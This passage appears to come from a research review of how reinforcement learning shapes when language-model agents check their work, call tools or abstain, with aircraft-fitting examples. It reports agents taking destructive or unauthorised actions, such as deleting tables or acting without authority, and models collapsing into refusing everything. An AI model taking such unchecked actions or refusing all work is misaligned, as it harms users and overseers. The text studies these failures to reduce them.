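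To test this explanation, the researchers continued training with an efficiency reward that subtracted 0.05 points from a correct answer's score for each tool call. Compared with training on correctness alone, this reduced calls per problem across three tests by 66.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 5.1 to 1.7, and by 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model, from 2.8 to 1.1. Average accuracy fell by about one percentage point for the smaller model and rose slightly for the larger one. The smaller model's largest loss was on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, where accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. That test has only 30 problems, so chance may account for some of the difference.

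Zeng and colleagues also trained models to prefer correct answers that used few tool calls over answers that used many. This cut calls by 82.8% for one 32-billion-parameter model and raised its accuracy by about 3%. These experiments are good evidence that training on correctness alone can produce wasteful tool use, but they covered only mathematics with Python as the tool.

In the fleet example, some of this apparent waste would be worth paying for, because the stress analysis costs $50,000 and a gain of one part in 10,000 would save $200,000 on average.

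### What decides the direction

Training on correctness alone encourages tool use when attempts that use the tool are right more often than attempts that don't. This is common when the model cannot yet solve the problems by itself. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports such a case on an arithmetic puzzle, where reinforcement learning raised tool calls from fewer than one per attempt to about one and accuracy also improved. The search agents in VerlTool and Zeng and colleagues' models on competition mathematics fit the same explanation.

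Training encourages checking less as the model becomes more reliable. When every attempt in a group is right, correctness provides no signal for preferring one over another. For this reason, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, removed problems that a model always or never solved from one of their training sets. If a developer keeps such problems and adds even a tiny penalty for tool calls, the penalty alone determines which attempts have a positive advantage.

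The model's initial behavior matters too. Yu and colleagues trained a model that was already good at long reasoning and could also run code. It rarely ran code at the start, and its calls fell to almost zero during training, even though the reward included a small bonus for using the tool. A bonus has no effect when no attempt in a group makes a call, which may explain why this one failed. After the researchers first trained the model on examples of good tool use, it used the tool actively. The strongest of their other models reasoned for longer and made fewer calls, but more than 70% of those calls succeeded. A fall in calls can therefore also mean that an agent is choosing them better.

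Training on one set of questions can also affect tool use on others. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that a search agent answered correctly with at most two searches early in training. Late in training, the agent searched substantially more on the same questions, and misleading results led it to answer some of them incorrectly. Training on questions that needed a search had probably made the agent more likely to search in general.

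These findings suggest that an engineering agent's checking could first rise and then fall during training. While the model often chooses the wrong thickness, running a stress analysis makes a right answer much more likely, so training encourages it. Once the model is nearly always right, the analysis seldom changes the outcome, and a small penalty for running it or a bias against long attempts can make checking decline. The few remaining errors could still be serious enough to justify the analysis every time. Adding harder tasks, where the analysis often changes the answer, might preserve checking, but the search results suggest that adding them would also increase unnecessary checks.

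### Methods that remove redundant calls

Unnecessary tool calls waste time and money, and a bad search result can lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Time saved on a cabin bracket could be used for a better check of a wing fitting. The main difficulty is removing unnecessary calls without removing the ones that matter.

A uniform penalty does this badly. Chen, Zong and colleagues tested a method called OTC-PO, which rewards the agent for making fewer calls. On questions that require several facts, it reduced searches from 3.16 to 2.06 per question compared with ordinary training, but accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.3%. Their alternative, AKBE, has the model attempt each training question eight times without tools as well as several times with them. It then picks one attempt for the model to imitate:

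- If only the attempts with tools produced a right answer, the model imitates the one with the fewest calls.
- If any attempt without tools was right, the model imitates a right answer that used no tool.
- If every attempt was wrong, AKBE adds nothing to the ordinary training.

Training with AKBE led to 18% fewer searches than ordinary training across seven sets of questions and raised accuracy by 1.85 percentage points. On the questions requiring several facts, removing the examples of necessary calls from the training reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 43.6%, which was lower than with ordinary training.

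EAPO, which Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, developed, makes the penalty depend on how difficult the question is for the model. At least two of the 16 attempts at each question must use no tools. The method then multiplies the reward of an attempt that uses tools by

d + (1 − d) × exp(−β × extra calls)

where d is the share of attempts that were wrong, β sets the strength of the penalty, and extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any correct attempt. If most attempts are wrong, d is close to 1 and extra calls cost little. If most are right, extra calls can remove most of the reward.

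On three small models, EAPO made 18% to 25% fewer tool calls than GRPO and improved average performance by 7% to 10%. The method can reduce calls selectively. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the reduction came from searches, while tool use for mathematics stayed about the same (0.99 calls per problem, compared with 0.96 under GRPO) and accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.5%.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced tool calls without retraining the model. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has tasks ranging from small sums and famous facts to trillion-scale arithmetic and invented facts that no model could know. When they told models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly, accuracy fell by an average across six models of 11.3 percentage points per call saved on easy tasks and 31.5 on hard ones.

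The researchers' own method trains a probe, like the one Cheng and colleagues used, to predict from the model's hidden states whether it needs a tool. The harness then starts the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question." This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The model can still ignore the sentence, and the Llama models often did until the researchers enforced a reply format.

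### When internal knowledge is enough

These results depend on what the researchers counted as enough knowledge for a model to answer without a tool. Their standards suit everyday questions but are far too loose for questions about a wing fitting.

| Source | When the model's own knowledge counts as enough | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, high-knowledge problems | Right in more than 90% of 1,024 attempts | An error rate of almost 10% |
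| Zeng and colleagues, easy problems | Right in at least half of eight attempts | An error rate of 50% |
| AKBE | Right at least once in eight attempts | A model that is wrong 90% of the time passes on 57% of questions |
| When2Tool | Right when forced to answer without the tool | A model that is wrong half the time passes on half of tasks |

EAPO has no cut-off, but when 90% of attempts are right, extra calls can reduce a correct attempt's reward by up to 90%. Without tools, the six models solved an average of only 69.4% of When2Tool's easy tasks, which is too few to count as reliable.

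In engineering, AKBE's standard can train a model to imitate lucky guesses. If seven unaided attempts choose a lug that is too weak and one happens to choose a good thickness, the method trains the model to imitate that one. This can work for trivia, because imitating the right answer may teach the model a fact it can use again. A good guess about one lug is much less useful for the next, which may carry a different load.

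A model can rely on its internal knowledge for an engineering decision when its error rate without the check is below the break-even rate for that decision. A 10% error rate is about 3,600 times the break-even rate in the fleet example, but a model with that error rate can safely skip the $50,000 analysis for the test rig.

The harm from removing calls also depends on the stakes. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points for each call their method removed. If the same trade-off applied to lugs, which nobody has tested, skipping one $50,000 analysis would add an average loss of $3,600 in the test-rig case and about $72 million in the fleet case. Skipping it would therefore save money only on the test rig.

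Collecting more attempts would not make these methods suitable for the fleet. By the formula for clean records, even after 1,024 right answers in a row, the error rate could plausibly be 0.3%, about 100 times the break-even rate. Those answers would also all be to the same question. Comparing attempts with and without a check is therefore most useful for decisions where mistakes have minor consequences.

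## Penalising unchecked errors in training

For a decision that could ground a fleet, a developer can change the reward so that a wrong answer loses points instead of earning none. Researchers have tested this mainly on puzzles and exam questions, where the model can decline to answer. Engineering checks are harder because errors are much rarer and the penalties have to be much larger.

### Reinforced Hesitation

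After finding that a penalty stated in the prompt barely changed how often leading models abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues built the penalty into training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, turns the scoring rule from those prompts into the training reward: 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so abstaining pays below a confidence of λ / (1 + λ). Each training step has four parts:

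1. A program draws a batch of problems and adds an instruction that permits "I don't know".
2. The model makes eight attempts at each problem.
3. The program reads the final answer from each attempt and scores it.
4. Dr. GRPO, the variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, adjusts the weights.

The first experiment used puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with each of six penalties. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The paper reports error rates under 2% for every penalty from 1 upwards, although its figures for a penalty of 1 (77.5% right and 19.5% abstentions) imply about 3%. The models that kept answering abstained on 5% to 15% of easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of hard ones, so they had learned to distinguish easy puzzles from hard ones.

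Large penalties made training erratic. At λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. At λ = 20 the model ended up abstaining on everything.

A second experiment trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult competition mathematics.

| Penalty λ | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
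| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% |

To test whether the models abstained on the right problems, the researchers gave the same problems to the model trained without a penalty. It solved 88% of all problems, but only 34% of those that the λ = 1 model usually declined and 75% of those that the λ = 10 model declined. Most of the λ = 10 model's abstentions were therefore on problems that the unpenalised model solved, which in engineering would correspond to checks that confirm a sound design. Abstaining was still worthwhile, because at λ = 10 a model should abstain once its chance of error passes 9%, and the unpenalised model got about 25% of these declined problems wrong.

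Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train one model for all penalties. They drew the penalty λ at random from 0 to 10 for each problem and stated it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points across the whole range of stated penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. A model trained at the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better than this one. A model can ignore the stated penalty and still learn to abstain about as often as suits the average penalty, and training apparently produced something close to this.

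This is discouraging for an engineering agent, which has to treat a test rig and a wing fitting differently. A developer could train separate versions for different stakes and use the harness to select between them. Larger models might also respond better, especially if they are given a description of the part instead of a number of points.

### Replacing abstention with a check

The calculation in this part is reasoning from the method, not an experimental result. Suppose the model can buy a perfect check for k points. The check reveals any error and lets the model correct it, so a checked decision always scores 1 − k. An unchecked decision with error probability e has an average score of

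(1 − e) − e × λ = 1 − e × (1 + λ)

Checking is the better choice when

e > k / (1 + λ)

This is the break-even error rate for a perfect check when the loss from an unchecked error is 1 + λ. If k is 0.1 and e is 0.0001, λ must exceed 999 for the check to be worthwhile. In the fleet example, if the $50,000 analysis counts as 0.1 points, the $2 billion loss counts as 4,000 points.

Published experiments use much smaller penalties. The largest in Reinforced Hesitation was 20, and at that level the model stopped answering. *TIAR* (2026) examines the common choice of λ = 1, which sets the threshold for answering at 50% confidence on every question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead varies the reward for abstaining. Mohamadi and colleagues calculate that the range it tests is equivalent to penalties between 0.03 and 1.86.

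A penalty above 999 gives checking the higher average score, but during training the model incurs the penalty only once in 10,000 unchecked attempts. With λ = 1,999, checking scores 0.1 points higher on average, while the score of an unchecked attempt has a standard deviation of about 20 points, 200 times that difference. Measuring the difference to within 0.1 points either way would take about 160,000 unchecked attempts.

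The puzzle training used 256 problems per step and eight attempts at each. If half of those attempts skipped the check, about one step in ten would contain a failure. In the other nine, attempts that skip the check always score higher, so training discourages checks. When a failure occurs in a group of eight, Dr. GRPO gives the failed attempt an advantage of about −1,750, whereas the reward deducted for a check normally produces advantages of ±0.05. An update that large can damage abilities unrelated to checking.

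Developers commonly prevent this by *clipping*, which shrinks any update above a fixed size. Mohamadi and colleagues did this in the puzzle training. Clipping also removes much of the difference between penalties, since a 2,000-point penalty may then change the weights no more than a 20-point one. The model still receives nine updates towards skipping the check for every clipped update against skipping it.

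### Planting faults so that failures are common

A developer can avoid the very large penalty by choosing training tasks on which the model is wrong more often. If its unchecked answers are wrong 5% of the time, λ only has to exceed 0.1 / 0.05 − 1 = 1. At λ = 3, checking is again better by 0.1 points on average, but the standard deviation of an unchecked attempt's score is below 0.9 points. About 300 unchecked attempts are then enough to estimate the difference as precisely as 160,000 did before.

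The most realistic tasks would be ones where the model is confident and wrong, but at one such error in 10,000 analyses, collecting 500 of them would take about five million analyses. The developer could instead plant faults by revising the load in a later document, or by specifying an alloy whose data sheet gives an unusually low strength, so that the thickness the model would recall from experience is too small.

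Planted faults also make checking seem more valuable than it is in every other decision, so the developer has to correct for that. If faults are 500 times more common in training than in use, dividing every loss by 500 keeps the expected loss from skipping a check the same as in use. The fleet loss falls from 4,000 points to 8, and the test-rig loss falls from 0.2 points to 0.0004. Checking is still worthwhile for the fleet and wasteful for the test rig.

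Importance sampling achieves the same thing by giving each attempt a weight equal to its real frequency divided by its training frequency. *FIRE* (2022) used this method outside language models to train a system that decides where a computer network should run its services and keep backups. It included server failures in training more often than they really occur, then reduced their weight to compensate. The correction requires the real frequency, which is one of the least certain numbers in aircraft design. An estimate ten times too low would make checking look ten times less valuable than it is.

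The closest experiment on language models used mathematics problems with no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning could cut a model's rate of refusing such problems by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training set, the model recovered much of its ability to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement also carried over to factual questions. This supports the idea that a small share of planted cases can preserve a behaviour that ordinary training weakens, although declining an impossible problem is different from checking an answer that looks right.

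Developers already plant hazards when they train commercial models. According to OpenAI's system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, earlier versions were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore simulated a user who made conflicting edits while the model worked. An engineering version could simulate a colleague who changes the load on the lug halfway through the task.

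Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, adjust the penalty instead of the tasks. They penalise a wrong attempt more heavily if training has made it more likely than it was in the original model. This targets confident mistakes, but it can only penalise those the model makes during training.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Another approach is to maximise something other than the average score. One option is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the average score within a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Another is an exponential utility, under which each lost point counts for more than the one before. With risk aversion κ, checking is then the better choice when

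k < ln(1 − e + e × exp(κ × (1 + λ))) / κ

The table applies each rule to a model that loses 0.1 points for each check and is wrong once in 10,000 times. These figures are calculated, not measured.

| What training maximises | λ must exceed | Unchecked attempts that fail in training |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 999 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Average of the worst 5% of scores | 49 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Exponential utility with κ = 2 | 2.9 | 1 in 10,000 |
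| Average score, with planted faults | 1 | 1 in 20 |

Both risk-sensitive rules greatly reduce the penalty, but only the planted faults shorten the wait for a failure. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses the wait by combining CVaR with extreme value theory, which estimates very large losses from the pattern of moderately large ones. This could work for the lug if the score recorded how close each design came to breaking, so that a lug that held with 1% to spare counted as a near miss. A pass-or-fail score provides no moderately large losses to extrapolate from.

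*TAP*, whose proof about penalties came up in the discussion of GRPO, also introduces a risk-sensitive training method of the same name. It first standardises the scores in a group of G attempts, as GRPO does, to get a value z for each. It then calculates

weight = exp(−2z) / (sum of exp(−2z) over the group)

advantage = 1 − G × weight

The worst attempt receives most of the weight and therefore a strongly negative advantage.

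The researchers tested the method on SafeTask, a set of 1,295 simulated office and data tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to delete three old database tables. This is usually harmless, but sometimes the tables hold prices that exist nowhere else, and the agent can find out only by running a check. On average, a hazard was present in 12.4% of attempts, and the next table gives the share of those in which the agent caused harm.

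| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with eight times the penalty | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 94.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 95.9% | 56.9% |

TAP was the safest of the four in every row, and its agents still completed 94% to 99% of the tasks without a hazard. The rates of harm were high partly because most of the requests included an instruction to use as few tool calls as possible.

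The researchers also set the scores so that acting without a check earned more on average, which made skipping it the right choice under the reward. The column with the larger penalty is stronger evidence against GRPO, because multiplying a typical task's penalty by eight would make checking the better choice on average, yet GRPO still trained the agents to act directly. The natural comparison would be a larger penalty with a method that leaves out the division, such as Dr. GRPO, but *TAP* does not include it.

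Results were clearer on CAPE-Bench, where a hidden fact determines whether the agent has authority to act. Qwen3-8B acted without authority in 31.2% of the risky cases before training, 86.3% after GRPO and none after TAP. The TAP-trained model avoided doing so by asking permission first in almost every task, which took one extra call.

These hazards were far more common than the error in the lug example. On CAPE-Bench, the researchers drew the risky case 40% of the time in training and weighted it as if it occurred 10% of the time. TAP would probably fail on an error as rare as the one in the lug example, which occurs once in 10,000 unchecked attempts. In a group of eight with four checked attempts and one catastrophic failure, TAP gives each checked attempt an advantage of about +0.98. When all eight attempts are right, it gives each checked attempt −0.96, almost as large a penalty as under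 GRPO. A group with a failure therefore offsets only about one group without. The lug example has about 2,500 groups without a failure for each group with one, so TAP needs planted faults as well.

Like GRPO, TAP barely responds to the size of a large penalty, so it would not by itself teach a model to distinguish an expensive accident from a catastrophic one.

### Whether the habit lasts when real faults are rare

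Further training can remove a model's habit of checking, but the habit cannot fade through ordinary use without faults, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Shi and colleagues' result suggests that a round of ordinary training could undo much of the benefit, which is a reason to keep including planted faults until training ends.

The model might also learn to recognise tasks with planted faults and check only those. SafeTask guards against this by keeping the request, background information and tool descriptions identical whether or not a hazard is present. The reviewers rejected 14 draft tasks because an agent could have inferred the hazard without checking. Without such clues, the model can reliably avoid harm only by checking every time.

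Planted faults are often easier to spot than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed code that describes computer chips. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by language models, but only 9 of 504 bugs the researchers had planted in the same designs. A planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a real one is part of model-written code that looks right. For the lug, a load 20% above the one in the agent's notes would be a much better training case than a load ten times too large.

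One remedy is to collect accidental mistakes. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked coding agents to add features to existing programs and kept the bugs that the agents introduced unintentionally. Training on 1,200 of these bugs gave results 2% better than training on 3,000 bugs from other collections. An engineering team could similarly let an agent design many fittings without checks, analyse them all, and build training tasks around the agent's errors.

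Making the errors realistic may not be enough either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on planted errors did not teach models to correct themselves, even though the planted errors often exactly matched the models' natural mistakes. That task requires a model to find the flaw in its own reasoning. The failure may not carry over to a model with an external check, which only has to run the analysis, but it is a reason not to assume that any training on errors will teach a model to check.

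None of these experiments tests a habit against faults as rare as those in aircraft design. Even the rarest hazard in SafeTask affected about 6% of attempts. Waiting for real failures would make such a test very slow. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the rate of destructive actions in OpenAI's internal simulations was 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol (about one in 5,300) and 0.003% for GPT-5.5 (about one in 33,000).

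Testers can instead measure directly how often the agent checks, because on every attempt they can see whether it checked, even when the design is sound. If an agent checked 300 ordinary lugs in a row, the formula for clean records would put its rate of skipping checks at no more than about 1%. The lugs would have to resemble real work and contain no sign of a test.

### Refusing everything and checking everything

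The model that abstained on every puzzle at λ = 20 had not learned the best policy. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while a model that always abstains scores 0. They saw a different kind of collapse in a third experiment, on medical questions, where the λ = 10 model abstained 99.6% of the time. Abstaining almost every time was close to the best that such a weak model could do, because answering at that penalty raises the expected score only above 90.9% confidence, and none of the medical models was right on more than 87% of the questions it answered.

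Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training gets stuck in the harmful kind of collapse. If answering everything loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer. The model relies partly on the same internal signal for easy and hard questions, so it starts refusing easy ones too. Once it hardly ever answers, it has almost no attempts from which to learn that answering easy questions would earn points. Developers often add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but that term's effect on whether the model answers weakens at the same rate as the reward's effect.

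In their test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model at first answered nearly all of 500 factual questions that it knew well. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering fell to 0.8% or less, although it still got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. The collapse did not occur when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 to recover. *KARL* (2026) describes an irreversible collapse with a penalty of just 1. A developer could easily miss the problem, because the average score rises towards zero as the model stops answering.

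GRPO also distorts penalties by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Che and colleagues prove that this makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1 when at most one attempt in a group gives an answer. The same arithmetic applies to checks. If seven of eight attempts check the lug and one does not, the unchecked attempt has an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the values of k and λ. GRPO therefore pushes a model that nearly always checks to skip more checks, as long as its unchecked answers are right more than half the time.

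Che and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to answer every question and give its confidence, with rewards for both accuracy and honest confidence. The developer applies the confidence threshold for answering only when the model is in use. With this method, the share of questions the smaller model was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. Mohamadi and colleagues tested a similar design on mathematics and found that it did worse than Reinforced Hesitation at high penalties, by 0.19 points per question at λ = 10. However, because the threshold is not built into the model's weights, the developer can set a different one for each part.

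*CASEL* (2026) describes a controller of this kind. Before each action, it estimates the chance and consequences of failure, then compares options such as acting directly, verifying first or asking for approval. It chooses the option with the lowest combined total of expected harm, computation and interruption to people.

If training made the model check every decision, it would do much less damage than if it made the model always abstain, which would leave it delivering no designs. A model that always checks still delivers designs and loses at most the price of each check. Checking every time is the best policy for the fleet decision, so the habit wastes money only on decisions like the test rig.

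Whether checking every decision is a failure depends on the range of decisions the agent makes. A developer who trains only on decisions where an error could be catastrophic can't tell whether the agent is judging when a check is needed or checking indiscriminately, because it would check every time in either case. Including lower-stakes decisions, such as those about test rigs and cabin brackets, in both training and evaluation would show the difference. If the agent's only job is to size critical fittings, a rule in the harness can require the analysis without any special training.

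## Training models to act on their own doubt

Che and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards, which splits the decision to check into two parts. The first is estimating the chance that a proposal is wrong, and the second is deciding whether that chance justifies a check. A model can do the first and fail at the second. Cheng and colleagues found that models' hidden states indicated a need for a tool that the models did not call. Three methods from 2026 address the second part directly.

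### Giving the agent an estimate

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) estimated the relevant probabilities separately from the agent's decision and put them in the agent's prompt. They tested this on three tasks with one small model, Qwen3-8B. In each task, a right answer earns 1 point, each check multiplies that point by a number below 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

In the first task, one of three boxes holds a prize. The agent can guess which one or look inside a box first, but each look multiplies its eventual reward by γ. It should guess when the most likely box has a probability above γ. With probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28% and a γ of 0.2, guessing the second box earns 0.68 on average. In one game with these values, the model had the probabilities in its prompt but its reasoning was switched off. It looked in the first box, then the second, and earned only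 0.04. With reasoning on, it followed the best policy in 94% of games when it had the probabilities and in 23% when it did not. The model could therefore judge whether a check was worth the lost reward when it had the probabilities and could reason before acting.

The second task used 1,000 trivia questions, which the agent could answer immediately or after retrieving a document. The model's true chance of getting a question right is unknown, so Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and corrected its estimate. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right, and calibration error is the average gap between the two. Before correction, the error was 0.618, or about 62 percentage points. The researchers used separate questions to fit a rising curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, which cut the error to 0.029.

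A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Without retrieval, the model got 22.6% of the questions right. Replacing every confidence estimate with 22.6% would also bring the error close to zero, but the agent would have no reason to check one question rather than another. The corrected estimates did help a little, raising the agent's average reward from 0.283 to 0.293, compared with 0.226 for never retrieving and 0.213 for always retrieving.

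In the third task, the agent had to load a data file without seeing its format. It could test one feature of the format, such as the character that separates the columns, or run code based on a guess. A small separate program predicted the format from the filename and was right 67% of the time.

| Agent | Average reward | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.229 | 95.8% |
| Untrained, with predictions | 0.240 | 94.5% |
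| Reinforcement learning | 0.259 | 99.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, with predictions | 0.268 | 99.1% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that tested before running code at every price setting. The agent trained with predictions changed the order of these steps as the prices changed. It earned 3.5% more reward overall, but the gain was statistically significant only at the two price settings where running code cost no more than a test. The reward was 0.251 with predictions that were right 52% of the time and 0.203 with confidently wrong ones, both below the reward from ordinary training.

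### A reward without losses

The predictions raised the reward even though wrong answers rose from 0.3% to 0.9%. The increase is about seven answers in 1,200 attempts, so it may be chance, but this reward would favour accepting more errors to avoid checks. Suppose a perfect check multiplies the reward by 0.95. An agent that checks gets 0.95, while one that is 97% sure and answers immediately gets 0.97 on average. To maximise its reward, the agent should skip the check whenever its chance of error is below 5%. If the answer is the thickness of the lug in the fleet example, a 3% chance of error is an expected loss of $60 million, while the analysis costs $50,000.

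This happens because a wrong answer earns zero, whereas in Reinforced Hesitation it loses λ points. A developer could make up for the missing penalty by moving the multiplier closer to 1. For a perfect $50,000 check against a $2 billion loss, the right multiplier is 0.999975. An agent that reasons from numbers in its prompt could use that figure directly. Training on it would be harder because Ding and colleagues used GRPO, which discourages the check just as strongly at 0.999975 as at 0.95 in any group where every attempt is right.

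### From a stated probability to a decision

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, state the cost of each kind of mistake. Their models read evidence about an uncertain event and choose between ACT and HOLD. Acting when the event does not happen costs c_FP, and holding when it does happen costs c_FN. If p is the probability of the event, acting is the better choice when

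p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

In one of their cases, the event is a student dropping out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support once the chance of dropping out reaches 9.1%. For the lug, the event is that the part is too weak, and ACT means running a perfect analysis. An unnecessary analysis costs c, and missing a weak lug costs L − c more than analysing it, so the threshold is c / L, the break-even error rate.

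The researchers built 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects including finance, medicine and equipment failure. They first asked each model for the probability of the event from the evidence alone. In a fresh conversation, they gave it the same evidence with the costs added and asked for a probability and an action. Before training, when six small models (roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters) answered without working through the problem, a quarter to a half of their actions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Adding the costs also changed their probabilities, although the evidence was the same.

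Yamin and colleagues then used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. Each example paired a probability the model had given earlier with the action the formula gives for it. This trained the model to choose an action based on its probability, without specifying what that probability should be. When the examples included the calculation, three of the six models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of decisions with familiar wording.

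The skill carried over to new subjects better than to new ways of describing the costs. Five of the six models trained on short answers had error rates at most 3 percentage points higher on unfamiliar subjects than on familiar ones. When a question described the costs in an unfamiliar way, such as a bet instead of a protective measure, 16% to 43% of the models' decisions were still inconsistent. Engineering documents describe consequences in many ways, so training examples for a design agent would need the same variety.

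In a second experiment, half of the problems omitted one or both costs and had an irrelevant sentence of similar length in their place. For these problems, the model was supposed to give a probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide. When untrained models answered directly, they correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training on short answers, one model did so in 85% of cases and the other five in at least 93%. These models were worse at deciding when both costs were present, so the researchers paired each with a second model. The first looked for missing costs and passed complete problems to the second, which made the decision. Five of the six pairs were fully correct in 88% to 99% of cases. A lug drawing may omit the cost of a failure, and an agent that notices this can ask for it before deciding.

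The training rewards consistency rather than accuracy. A model that puts the chance of a weak lug at 0.001% when it is really 1% can skip the analysis and still be consistent. The stakes were also mild. One mistake was at most ten times as bad as the other, whereas the ratio in the fleet example is about 40,000 to one.

### Penalising early answers even when they are right

A *process reward* scores individual steps of an attempt. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, base theirs on the evidence the agent has when it acts. Their training tasks run in a simulator that holds the hidden answer and the rules connecting it to what the agent sees. From these rules, the simulator calculates the *posterior*, the exact probability of each possible answer given the evidence so far. A program called the teacher uses the posterior to look ahead and assigns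 a probability to each action the agent could take next. The reward for a step is then

reward = log(probability that the teacher takes this action)

In one scene, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent has already lifted two. Lifting either of the others will settle the question, so the teacher almost always lifts one, and doing so earns a reward close to 0. The teacher would submit cup 4 without looking only about six times in 10,000, so that guess earns −7.42, whether or not the cylinder is there. An unnecessary extra step delays the answer by one turn and loses about 0.2 in most of the games, so answering too early loses about 37 times as much reward as wasting a step.

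A reward based on the posterior could solve the problem of rare failures by subtracting the expected loss every time the agent skips the stress analysis, whether or not the part fails. With $2 billion at stake and one lug in 10,000 too weak, skipping the analysis would incur a $200,000 penalty, while running it would cost $50,000. Every attempt would then show the advantage of checking, whereas measuring a similar advantage from outcomes took about 160,000 unchecked attempts.

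However, Sin and colleagues did not include the size of a loss, L. Their teacher's calculation uses the chance of being right and the number of steps, and they counted evidence as sufficient once the most likely answer reached a probability of 95%. That threshold is far too low for a wing fitting, so an engineering version would have to add L to the calculation.

The experiments used three small models that work with images and text, all trained on HiddenGames, a set of games with hidden answers. The other two benchmarks, one of visual puzzles and one of simulated household robot tasks, were not used in training. The table averages results across the three models, and its last column covers slightly fewer tasks than the others.

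| Benchmark | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, GRPO on outcomes | Accuracy, posterior reward | Answered with sufficient evidence, untrained and posterior reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 24.7% | 26.8% | 38.6% | 8%, 51% |
| Pro-Worlds (puzzles) | 17.4% | 15.1% | 30.2% | 0.4%, 12% |
| RoboQuest (robot tasks) | 34.7% | 32.0% | 59.3% | 36%, 74% |

Before each action, the agent also wrote down which answers it still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and untrained models had named several answers, they still committed to one on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After training, they did so on 0.1% to 2.2%.

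The trained agents did not get better at interpreting evidence. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before training, and wrong answers given with sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% of episodes to 10–15%. In design work, such an agent might run the stress analysis and then misread the result. Also rewarding the written list of possible answers did not help, and it made one model commit almost every time it named a single answer, whether or not the evidence supported it.

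### What an aircraft design team could supply

| Method | What it needs | What a design team has |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | The price of each check and a calibrated chance of error for each decision | Prices, and enough past cases for common parts but few for new ones |
| Yamin and colleagues | The cost of each kind of mistake | The price of the check and a rough estimate of the loss |
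| Sin and colleagues | A simulator that can calculate the correct probabilities during training | Invented exercises, but no exact probabilities for real projects |

The losses are the easiest of these to obtain, since rough figures are usually enough. A team could borrow the FAA's four severity levels, assign a loss to each, and have someone other than the agent choose the level.

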